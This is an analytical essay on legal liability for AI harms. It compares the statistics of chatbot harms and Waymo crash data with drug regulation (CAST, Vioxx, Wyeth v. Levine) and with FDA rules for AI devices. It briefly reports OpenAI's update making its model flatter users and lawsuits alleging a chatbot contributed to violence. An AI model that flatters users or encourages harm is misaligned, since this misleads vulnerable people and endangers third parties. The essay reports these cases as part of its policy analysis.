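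Some courts already do something similar in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, but Washington's Supreme Court let his widow's case go ahead.

The obvious objection is that the 150 people whom the update harmed would get only 13% of their losses, while most of the money would go to people it didn't harm. There would also be up to 1,150 lawsuits. If they cost a dollar for every dollar paid out, as in the estimates Shavell cites, that would be another $300 million. The right percentage is also uncertain. Even with a perfect baseline, chance variation would leave it between about 8% and 18%. If a study found a 2% increase in risk, every injured user would be entitled to 2% of their losses, even though the increase might be due entirely to a flaw in the study.

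Market-share liability solves a different problem, which is that a victim can't tell which company made the product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and after so many years she couldn't say which one had made her mother's pills. California's Supreme Court let her recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Someone who blames a chatbot for an injury usually knows which company is responsible for the chatbot, because the company has their account, but can't show that the injury wouldn't have happened without it. Chatbots also differ from one another, so dividing damages by market share would charge a careful developer for harm caused by a careless developer's model.

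The third possibility is that a public authority sues or fines the company for the total harm. British Columbia passed a law in 2000 that lets the province recover the cost of treating smokers from tobacco companies using population statistics, without identifying individual patients. The province must still prove that the company breached a duty, so the rate of harm determines only how much the company owes.

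Public enforcement is probably the most promising remedy for a small increase in a common harm, because only it can charge the company for all the harm in one case instead of a thousand separate trials. But the victims get nothing unless the money goes into a fund for them, and an agency can be timid or partisan. The agency also has to allow for chance. If the company behind a harmless chatbot had to pay $2 million for every event above 1,000 and got nothing back in years with fewer, luck alone would cost it about $25 million a year on average. A sensible agency would therefore act only on an excess too large for luck to explain, which would leave some real harm unpunished.

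### What a trial before release could have found

The company might have tested the update on 10,000 users for a year before releasing it. That group would average about one serious self-harm event without the update and 1.15 with it. No analysis could detect the difference, and nearly a third of such trials would have no events.

A trial with no events still puts an upper limit on the risk, which statisticians estimate with the rule of three. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper 95% limit on the risk. For 10,000 users, the limit is three in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 events a year among 10 million. The company could see no events in its trial and still be unable to rule out a tripling of self-harm. Drug trials can miss rare side effects for the same reason.

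Making the trial bigger helps only slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the company would need about 7.5 million people with the update and 7.5 million without it. If it split its 10 million users in half, it would have a little over a 60% chance. (The 1,150 events stood out more clearly because the example supplies the baseline exactly, which no real company could do.)

Common harms are far easier to study. If 20% of users were lonely and an update raised that to 23%, also a 15% increase, a trial with about 2,900 people in each group would have the same 80% chance of detecting it. A developer therefore has a much better excuse for missing a rise in self-harm before release than for missing a rise in loneliness.

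### The case for judging a fleet by its average

Driverless cars are the clearest case for judging a system by its rate of harm, because crashes are hard to hide, companies can count the miles driven, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. A human driver's crash reflects one person's skill and attention, but the same program drives every car in a fleet, so the fleet's record resembles that of a single driver with enormous experience.

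Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, accepts that automated cars may be statistically safer than human drivers as soon as they go on sale but will still have accidents. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, expects the manufacturer to be sued after most of these accidents, on the theory that better software would have avoided the collision. Jurors will often struggle to decide whether it would have. A court that judged the cars by their overall crash rate could ask a simpler question, such as whether the fleet crashes less than half as often as human drivers.

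Supporters of this approach also worry that fear of lawsuits will delay safer systems. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, estimated in June that its cars were preventing one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days. By that estimate, keeping a service of that size off the road for six months would have led to about 23 more such crashes, and nobody would have sued the company over them.

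### What the Waymo figures show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same five areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
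| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Most of the avoided injury crashes would have been at intersections, where Waymo had 15 against an expected 404. The smallest percentage reduction was 48%, for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and leave out freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

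Other differences remain. Waymo has no data for adjusting the comparison by time of day, and its cities get little snow. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But if their injury crash rate were half the average, it would be about 1.9 per million miles, still nearly three times Waymo's.

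Results based on few miles can look better than they are. For Atlanta, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes, based on none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, while the human rate is 0.22. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles. The upper limit there is 0.045, less than a third of the human rate there, so the Los Angeles result is much stronger evidence of a reduction.

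Deaths are even rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Counting crashes regardless of fault prevents a company from explaining away its failures, but it also means including crashes like this one.

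Waymo's crash data are public and outsiders have reached similar conclusions, which matters because a company's figures about itself deserve some suspicion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the institute of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, which found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. In San Francisco the reduction in all crashes was only 35%, whereas Waymo's newer figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two studies cover different years and count different events, so both can be right.

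### How US regulators count crashes

Much of this evidence exists because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

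According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For driverless cars, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies report some less serious driverless crashes monthly, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Until June 2025, they had to report every driverless crash, and had one day to report the most serious ones.

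The order requires companies to report crashes, but not how many cars they run or how far those cars travel, and NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted its counts for either. A company with 100 crashes could therefore be safer than one with ten. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors did not at the time of the IIHS study, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company.

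They also had to discard many reports, because they judged that a human driver would probably have told the police about only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. Under the old rules, even scraping the car's underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash.

Driver-assistance systems have the opposite problem, because some crashes never reach the regulator. A manufacturer's duty to report begins only when it learns of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post, two weeks after it happened. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to report crashes. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to find and report their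 crashes. Otherwise, a manufacturer that looks less carefully for crashes will report fewer of them and appear safer.

A driverless car can also hit someone when there are no witnesses. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report for the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes a hypothetical crash in which an empty car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. Most people surveyed about such crashes expected the car to stop, call the police and record the scene. If it does none of these, the crash may never be counted in the statistics or lead to a lawsuit.

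### When a safer system causes an avoidable crash

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports the company's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, that impact would have had more than five times the energy.

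That is a strong defence of how the car reacted, but NHTSA is asking whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a school zone in the first place. Education Week (2026) reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A careful driver might have seen them and slowed down before anyone ran out. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 15 mph that braked just as hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached the child.

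If a court found that the car should have been going slower, Waymo's average would be a weak defense. Courts don't excuse a surgeon's careless operation because the surgeon's other patients did well. Waymo would still benefit from its good record if it were held responsible for this crash, because a company that has three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58 faces far fewer claims. The usual objection is that even a small bill is a new cost, since carmakers don't currently pay for their customers' bad driving. But Waymo's passengers no longer pay for that driving themselves, and the company can include the cost in the fare, much as a driver pays for insurance.

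Defenders of averages have a better argument about software, which is that changing the program to prevent one crash can cause others. A car that crawled past every parked SUV might be hit from behind more often. So the useful question about an avoidable crash is whether a different program would have prevented it without making the fleet more dangerous overall. A low average crash rate makes that harder for the plaintiff to show, but not impossible.

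School buses are an easier case. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses with flashing red lights. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix that it said it had finished installing in November. Most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after that. Crash rates wouldn't reveal this fault, because a car can pass a bus illegally without hitting anyone. It is also hard to imagine how ignoring a bus's red lights could make the cars safer elsewhere, so Waymo's average crash rate is no reason to leave the fault unfixed.

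A lower overall rate of harm can also hide a change in who gets hurt. The ITU report warns that automated driving may reduce harm overall but bring new kinds of collision that the public finds unacceptable. Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point so far, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. A fleet that protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians could have the same overall rate of harm as Waymo's, but it should be judged very differently.

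Fodouop would use both the individual crash and the fleet's data. NHTSA would reconstruct each crash from the car's recordings, test possible changes in a simulator, and update its safety standards for every company. That seems more useful than asking a jury whether the software was reasonable. But NHTSA would need expertise that it had not begun to build when Fodouop was writing, and the process wouldn't compensate the child.

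### Chatbots and wellbeing

Chatbot developers have plenty of data about exposure but very little about harm. A car's sensors can detect a collision, but people who harm themselves usually do so away from the app, and the developer may never find out.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated how many users discuss suicide, also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million people. It estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though this group may overlap with the other groups.

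These figures count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Some were in crisis before they opened the app, and it may have helped some of them. In a US government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in 2023. That yearly figure for Americans isn't comparable with a weekly figure for ChatGPT's users, but any service with 800 million users will encounter many suicidal people even if it never makes anyone worse. OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The company judged the replies by its own standards, and nobody has shown how closely the rate of unsatisfactory replies tracks the rate of injuries.

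To study milder harms, Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, the people who had used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Everyone also had the chatbot, so the study can't show how they would have felt without it.

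Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing a design choice in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with its users, and randomly assigned people to different versions. People found moderately relationship-seeking models the most appealing. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. The experiments involved 3,532 people, enough to study moods and attachment but far too few to study suicide.

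Surveys can reach more people, but they make causation harder to establish. In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

That would happen even if AI companions had no effect on anyone. Imagine 1,000 young people, of whom 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, and so do 29% of the others, which makes 332 users, about a third of the total. Of the users, 30% are lonely, compared with 15% of everyone else. The companions appear to double loneliness when they only attracted lonely people. They could be reducing loneliness a little and still look harmful in a survey. Gallup's result is a good reason to run an experiment, but a court shouldn't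 treat it as proof of harm.

The largest developers have enough users to run that experiment. A company with 800 million users could randomly assign 7.5 million to each group and release an update to one group first. The obstacle would be learning what happened to those people afterward. The company could perhaps ask them, or link their accounts to health records with their consent, but the people in the worst trouble may be the least likely to reply or consent.

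### Whose result is it?

Even a good experiment may not show whether the developer or the deployer deserves the credit or blame. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, though stronger students gained the most. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those from the lessons alone. Students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October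 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

AI tutors may work when a teacher is in charge, but the trials also differed in the tutor, the students' ages, the country and how researchers measured learning. Any of these could explain the gap in results. To separate the developer's contribution from the school's, researchers would have to vary the tutor and the kind of supervision separately.

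Suppose researchers found that one AI tutor raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations in supervised classes but lowered them by 0.3 when students used it alone, while a rival tutor raised scores in class and did not lower them when students used it alone. A school that let students use the first tutor alone made a bad choice. But the rival shows that a safer design was possible, and the developer could have expected students to use its tutor without supervision. The school's choice and the tutor's design both contributed to the loss, and no single percentage of it can be attributed to the tutor.

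The Tennessee result raises a further difficulty, because a trial of access measures the product and its deployment together. If only one student in ten used a tutor that helped its users by 0.2 standard deviations, the average gain across the class would be 0.02. The developer could say that the product works and the schools failed to get students to use it. The schools could reply that they paid for something students would use. A school needs the combined measure before buying, but it can understate both the benefit and the harm to the students who use the tutor.

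This problem hardly arises with Waymo, which both develops the driving software and runs the taxis, or with ChatGPT when OpenAI provides it directly to the public. It matters most when a developer sells one model to hundreds of schools, hospitals or employers. A regulator could then compare the deployers. If scores fell at nearly every school that used an AI tutor, the developer would need to explain why. If they fell at only one school in 50, the regulator should probably check whether that school's students were already falling behind and, if they weren't, start by investigating the school.

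## Medicines: trials before approval and surveillance after it

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first measure the drug's effects on people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the benefits justify the risks, and keeps collecting evidence after the drug goes on sale. Sharkey thinks AI law should copy much of this system.

### Proving that a drug works

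Under a 1938 law, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. An application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in Europe were taking for nausea. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to babies born with severely malformed limbs. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where it never went on general sale.

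Although thalidomide was a failure of safety, Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring proof of effectiveness. Even a small risk is not worth taking if a drug does nothing for the patient. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, and the FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold. The agency also reviewed the drugs it had allowed since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

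The company first tests a drug in the laboratory, usually including tests on animals. Trials in people then get larger as the evidence improves:

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for side effects and early signs of benefit |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Measure benefit and harm, usually against a placebo or another treatment |

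According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those get through phase 3. Only about one in 16 gets through all three. Even after all three phases, a side effect that none of 3,000 patients had could still affect one patient in 1,000, by the rule of three.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company generally may not promote it for them.

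A drug's maker doesn't have to know why it works. Lithium's label has long said that nobody knows how it treats mania. The FDA does look at design and care, since it reviews the drug's chemistry, inspects factories and checks trial records. But a good theory and a well-run factory don't make up for worse outcomes in the patients who took the drug.

### CAST and the misleading heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very well. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the result that matters, in this case survival.

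The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the patients lived longer. The researchers tried the drugs on each patient, kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, and randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Most of the difference came from fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent.

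Doctors would probably never have discovered this from their own patients. A doctor who treated 25 such people would have lost about two with the drugs and one without them, and would have blamed the heart disease. The formula for the probability of causation gives a 58% chance that the drug caused any given death among the patients who took it. That would be enough for a civil court, but it could not have been calculated without the placebo group.

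CAST shows that a surrogate needs evidence of its own, not just a plausible explanation of why it should work. Surrogates can still be useful. The FDA still accepts lower blood pressure as grounds for approving blood pressure drugs, because many trials have linked it to fewer strokes.

### Watching a drug after approval

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA. A manufacturer that learns of a serious, unexpected one has 15 days to report it. These reports are best for detecting unusual injuries. Most doctors had never seen limb defects like those thalidomide caused in babies, so a few cases were enough to alarm them. Reports are much worse for detecting an increase in a common condition, and they don't show how many people took the drug without problems.

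In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching health records, with data on 100 million people by 2012. In the resulting system, Sentinel, insurers and healthcare providers keep their own records, run the FDA's analysis on them and send back the totals. The FDA can then compare rates of harm among people who took different drugs. But nobody assigned those drugs at random, so a drug can look dangerous because doctors gave it to sicker patients.

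The same law let the FDA order companies to run follow-up studies and change their labels, which it had previously had to negotiate. The FDA can also withdraw approval, though this is slow if the company resists. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company ran another trial. That trial, of about 1,700 women, found no benefit. Its results came out in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023.

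### Vioxx

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause bleeding ulcers. Merck designed Vioxx to relieve pain while sparing the stomach, and the FDA approved it in May 1999. Two trials, VIGOR (Bombardier and colleagues, 2000) and APPROVe (Bresalier and colleagues, 2005), then revealed its effects on the heart. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published both.

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
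| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 who had had bowel polyps |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Main question | Does Vioxx cause fewer stomach injuries? | Does Vioxx prevent new polyps? |
| Harm to the heart and circulation | 20 heart attacks on Vioxx, 4 on naproxen | 46 people with heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events on Vioxx, 26 on placebo |

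VIGOR showed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, as Merck had claimed. Patients taking Vioxx had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 among those taking naproxen. But they also had five times as many heart attacks. Merck said naproxen had protected the other patients, much as low-dose aspirin can. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

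Merck had the results by March 2000. That month its head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an email that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and that they came from the way the drug worked. Merck disclosed the difference publicly the same month but attributed it to naproxen. The published paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks. In 2005 the journal's editors wrote that at least two of the authors had known about all three more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the three had happened after the planned cut-off date for counting heart attacks, which was about a month before the cut-off for stomach events.

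The FDA added VIGOR's heart results to the label in April 2002, but Merck never completed a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial about polyps. Patients taking Vioxx had 1.50 clotting events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 among those taking a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, the difference couldn't be explained by naproxen protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

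Merck could perhaps have withdrawn Vioxx much earlier. Jüni and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in 2004, combined the trials and found that by the end of 2000 there was good evidence that Vioxx more than doubled the risk of a heart attack. Merck rejected their analysis. Individual doctors had almost no chance of noticing the extra risk. At the rates in the APPROVe trial, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have expected 0.75 clotting events a year, compared with 0.39 if the patients had taken a placebo. Among a million patients, the same difference would be 7,200 extra events a year.

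Causation was as hard to prove in court as in the clinic. A relative risk of 1.92, as in APPROVe, gives a 48% chance that Vioxx caused a given patient's heart attack, just short of what a civil court requires. In 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of Robert Ernst, who had died while taking the drug. An appeals court later threw out the award because she hadn't shown that a blood clot had killed him. Merck won most of the trials that followed, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle tens of thousands of claims. Claimants had to show that they had received at least 30 pills and taken Vioxx in the 14 days before a heart attack or stroke. Those conditions are a rough substitute for proof of causation, and some of the money must have gone to people who would have had heart attacks anyway.

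### Why approval doesn't always protect the maker

Section 402A of the Second Restatement made sellers strictly liable for defective products, but comment k makes an important exception for drugs and other "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm but prevented a dreadful death. The seller of such a product isn't strictly liable if it prepared the product properly and gave a proper warning. California applies the exception to every prescription drug, while many other states decide drug by drug. The Third Restatement protects sellers even more, treating a drug's design as defective only if informed doctors wouldn't prescribe it to any class of patients.

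AI developers might want a similar exception for systems that help many people and occasionally injure one. They would have trouble meeting the "unavoidably" condition, because a developer can retrain a model or put a filter in front of it, whereas a chemist can't remove a molecule's side effect without changing the molecule. The exception would cover only the harm that remains after the developer has taken such measures.

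Most drug cases are therefore about warnings. A manufacturer has to warn of dangers it knows or should know about, including those that emerge after approval. It normally warns the doctor, who decides whether the drug suits the patient.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court considered whether a patient can sue over a drug warning that the FDA has approved. Diana Levine, a musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine, and a clinician injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label mentioned this danger, but Levine argued that it should have told clinicians not to inject the drug in that way. At least 20 similar amputations had occurred before hers. A jury awarded her $7.4 million.

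Wyeth argued that it couldn't be liable under state law for using a label that the FDA, a federal agency, had approved. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. FDA rules allow a manufacturer to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have complied with both state law and the FDA's rules. It would have had a defence only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. The Court added that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers know more about their own products than the FDA does.

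How far approval protects a maker from lawsuits depends on how much freedom the maker has to act and how closely the FDA has reviewed the product. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that patients couldn't sue makers of generic drugs over inadequate warnings, because those companies must copy the original drug's label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that approval blocks most claims over high-risk medical devices that have been through the FDA's full review. Claims over devices that the FDA has cleared because they resemble an existing one can usually go ahead. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, explains the difference by comparing the full review, which took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours, with the quicker one, which took 20.

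### Sharkey's proposal

Sharkey would use the same principle for AI. Under what she calls the agency reference model, a court would ask whether a lawsuit relies on evidence of risk that the regulator has not yet considered. If so, the suit should proceed, but approval should block it if the regulator has already weighed and accepted that risk. A company would then have a reason to report any danger it discovered, because doing so could protect it from later claims.

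Sharkey also wants the FDA to shift its effort from reviewing AI products before release to monitoring them afterwards, since a system that learns from use can change after any review. Lawsuits would help by forcing companies to hand over documents. The regulator would then learn of the danger and tighten the rules, and the next company would know what to look for. She thinks this is particularly useful while a technology is new and nobody knows enough to write good rules. Most AI has no equivalent of the FDA, so there is usually no approval that could block a suit.

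Sharkey's framework also covers systems that several companies build together. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that companies that sold turbines and other equipment without asbestos could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, the developer of a general model could have to warn about dangers that appear when another company adapts it. If a user contributed to the harm, Sharkey would ask who could have prevented it most cheaply, rather than trace each output to one party.

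The Vioxx case offers only limited support for this plan. Lawsuits brought out Merck's emails, which did a lot to show what the company knew. But a randomised trial established the drug's danger, and most of the suits came after Merck withdrew it. Patients can't sue over an injury they don't suspect, and few would have thought of blaming a painkiller for a heart attack. Lawsuits can therefore reveal a hidden danger only after somebody has reason to look for it.

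Geistfeld sees the same weakness. In his Consumer Finance Monitor interview, he calls drugs the closest analogy to AI in tort law, because in both cases courts often know only that a product raises the probability of harm. He expects causation to be among the hardest problems. He points out that a developer's duty of care has no practical effect if no injured person can ever prove causation. He suspects that some cases will need targeted strict liability rules.

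Relying more on surveillance after release also exposes more people to a product before its effects are well understood. A drug reaches perhaps 100 people, then several hundred, then 3,000, before it reaches millions. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users went from a small group of testers to the general public. Surveillance would have been useful there, but so would releasing the update to a few progressively larger groups first.

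### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A phase 3 trial tests whether one treatment helps one kind of patient. People use the same chatbot for recipes, tax advice and comfort after a bereavement, and a trial of its recipes wouldn't show how it responds to bereaved people. Doctors also use drugs for purposes the FDA hasn't approved, but they are trained to make that choice. A regulator could require trials only for the riskiest uses, but it would then have to stop companies from avoiding the trials by never mentioning those uses. According to Sharkey, a chatbot sold to clinicians for diagnosis would need FDA oversight. A general chatbot can answer the same diagnostic questions even if nobody has advertised it as a medical product.

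Researchers could control the dose in a chatbot trial, as they did in VIGOR by giving patients 50 mg of Vioxx a day. Chatbot users normally decide for themselves how long to talk, but researchers could randomly assign different time limits, or vary the model's behaviour, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking models. The dose would still be hard to define, because an hour of help with French verbs and an hour of discussing a conspiracy are equal only in length.

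Drug trials mostly record what happens to the people who take the drug. A chatbot can also contribute to violence against someone who has never used it, as the families in several of the suits against OpenAI allege. Trials would miss that harm unless researchers also monitored the people around each user. Drug regulation has some experience with harm to people who didn't take the drug themselves, since thalidomide injured children whose mothers had taken it. But researchers knew where to find those children, while a chatbot user's future victim may be a stranger.

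The most serious difference between medicines and AI models is that developers update their models. APPROVe's patients could take the same drug for three years, but a developer may replace a chatbot several times in that period, so a trial that long would produce strong evidence about a model that nobody uses any more. On the other hand, a developer can correct a dangerous model in days, whereas Merck couldn't fix Vioxx and had to withdraw it.

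### AI devices that change after approval

The FDA regulates AI as a medical device when the maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so the agency has had to deal with updates. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes and was the first device to make a diagnosis autonomously. Sharkey notes that the device's maker carries malpractice insurance and covers doctors who use it, much as if the software were a doctor. The FDA at first accepted only "locked" algorithms, whose behaviour does not change with use.

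Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company applying to sell an AI device can now submit a plan listing the modifications it expects to make. The company has to explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which modifications still need a new application.

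For example, the maker of an eye-scanning program might plan to retrain it on pictures from a new camera, and promise to release the new version only if it still catches 90% of diseased eyes. The FDA would judge the method and the threshold in advance, and the measured result would determine whether the update went out. This seems a sensible way to combine the two standards, but it works only if the company can list its changes and test them against a known right answer. The developer of a companion chatbot could promise to test every update, but would find it much harder to say what score makes a conversation safe.

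Generative AI, which produces text and images instead of choosing from fixed answers, also strains the device rules. By October 2023 the FDA had authorised nearly 700 AI devices, none of which used generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that do. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) explains that the requirements would depend on how serious the medical decision is and how independently the device acts. Before release, a device would undergo a "competency assessment" modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

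That would depart considerably from drug regulation, because new doctors don't go through placebo-controlled trials. Medical schools examine students on a wide range of problems, then let them treat patients under supervision that gradually relaxes. This suits a general-purpose system better than a separate trial for every use, but supervisors can judge whether a trainee's decision was reasonable more easily than whether it helped patients live longer. Prescribing encainide, for example, was reasonable by the standards of the time, before a trial showed that it increased deaths among heart attack survivors.

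A device may also depend on another company's general model. The FDA's paper suggests that monitoring might have to cover that model too, since an update to the model could change the device. The model's developer could place a confidential file about it with the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise any use of the model. The device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

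The paper has no legal force. It consists largely of 26 questions and isn't even draft guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS, *GenAI*) and has made AI one of its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is already trying supervision that relaxes as a system proves reliable. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a set of treatments the company has approved in advance. The system can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and doesn't handle severe acne.

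*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) reports three stages, as described by the company. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 more patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology describes closer supervision, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

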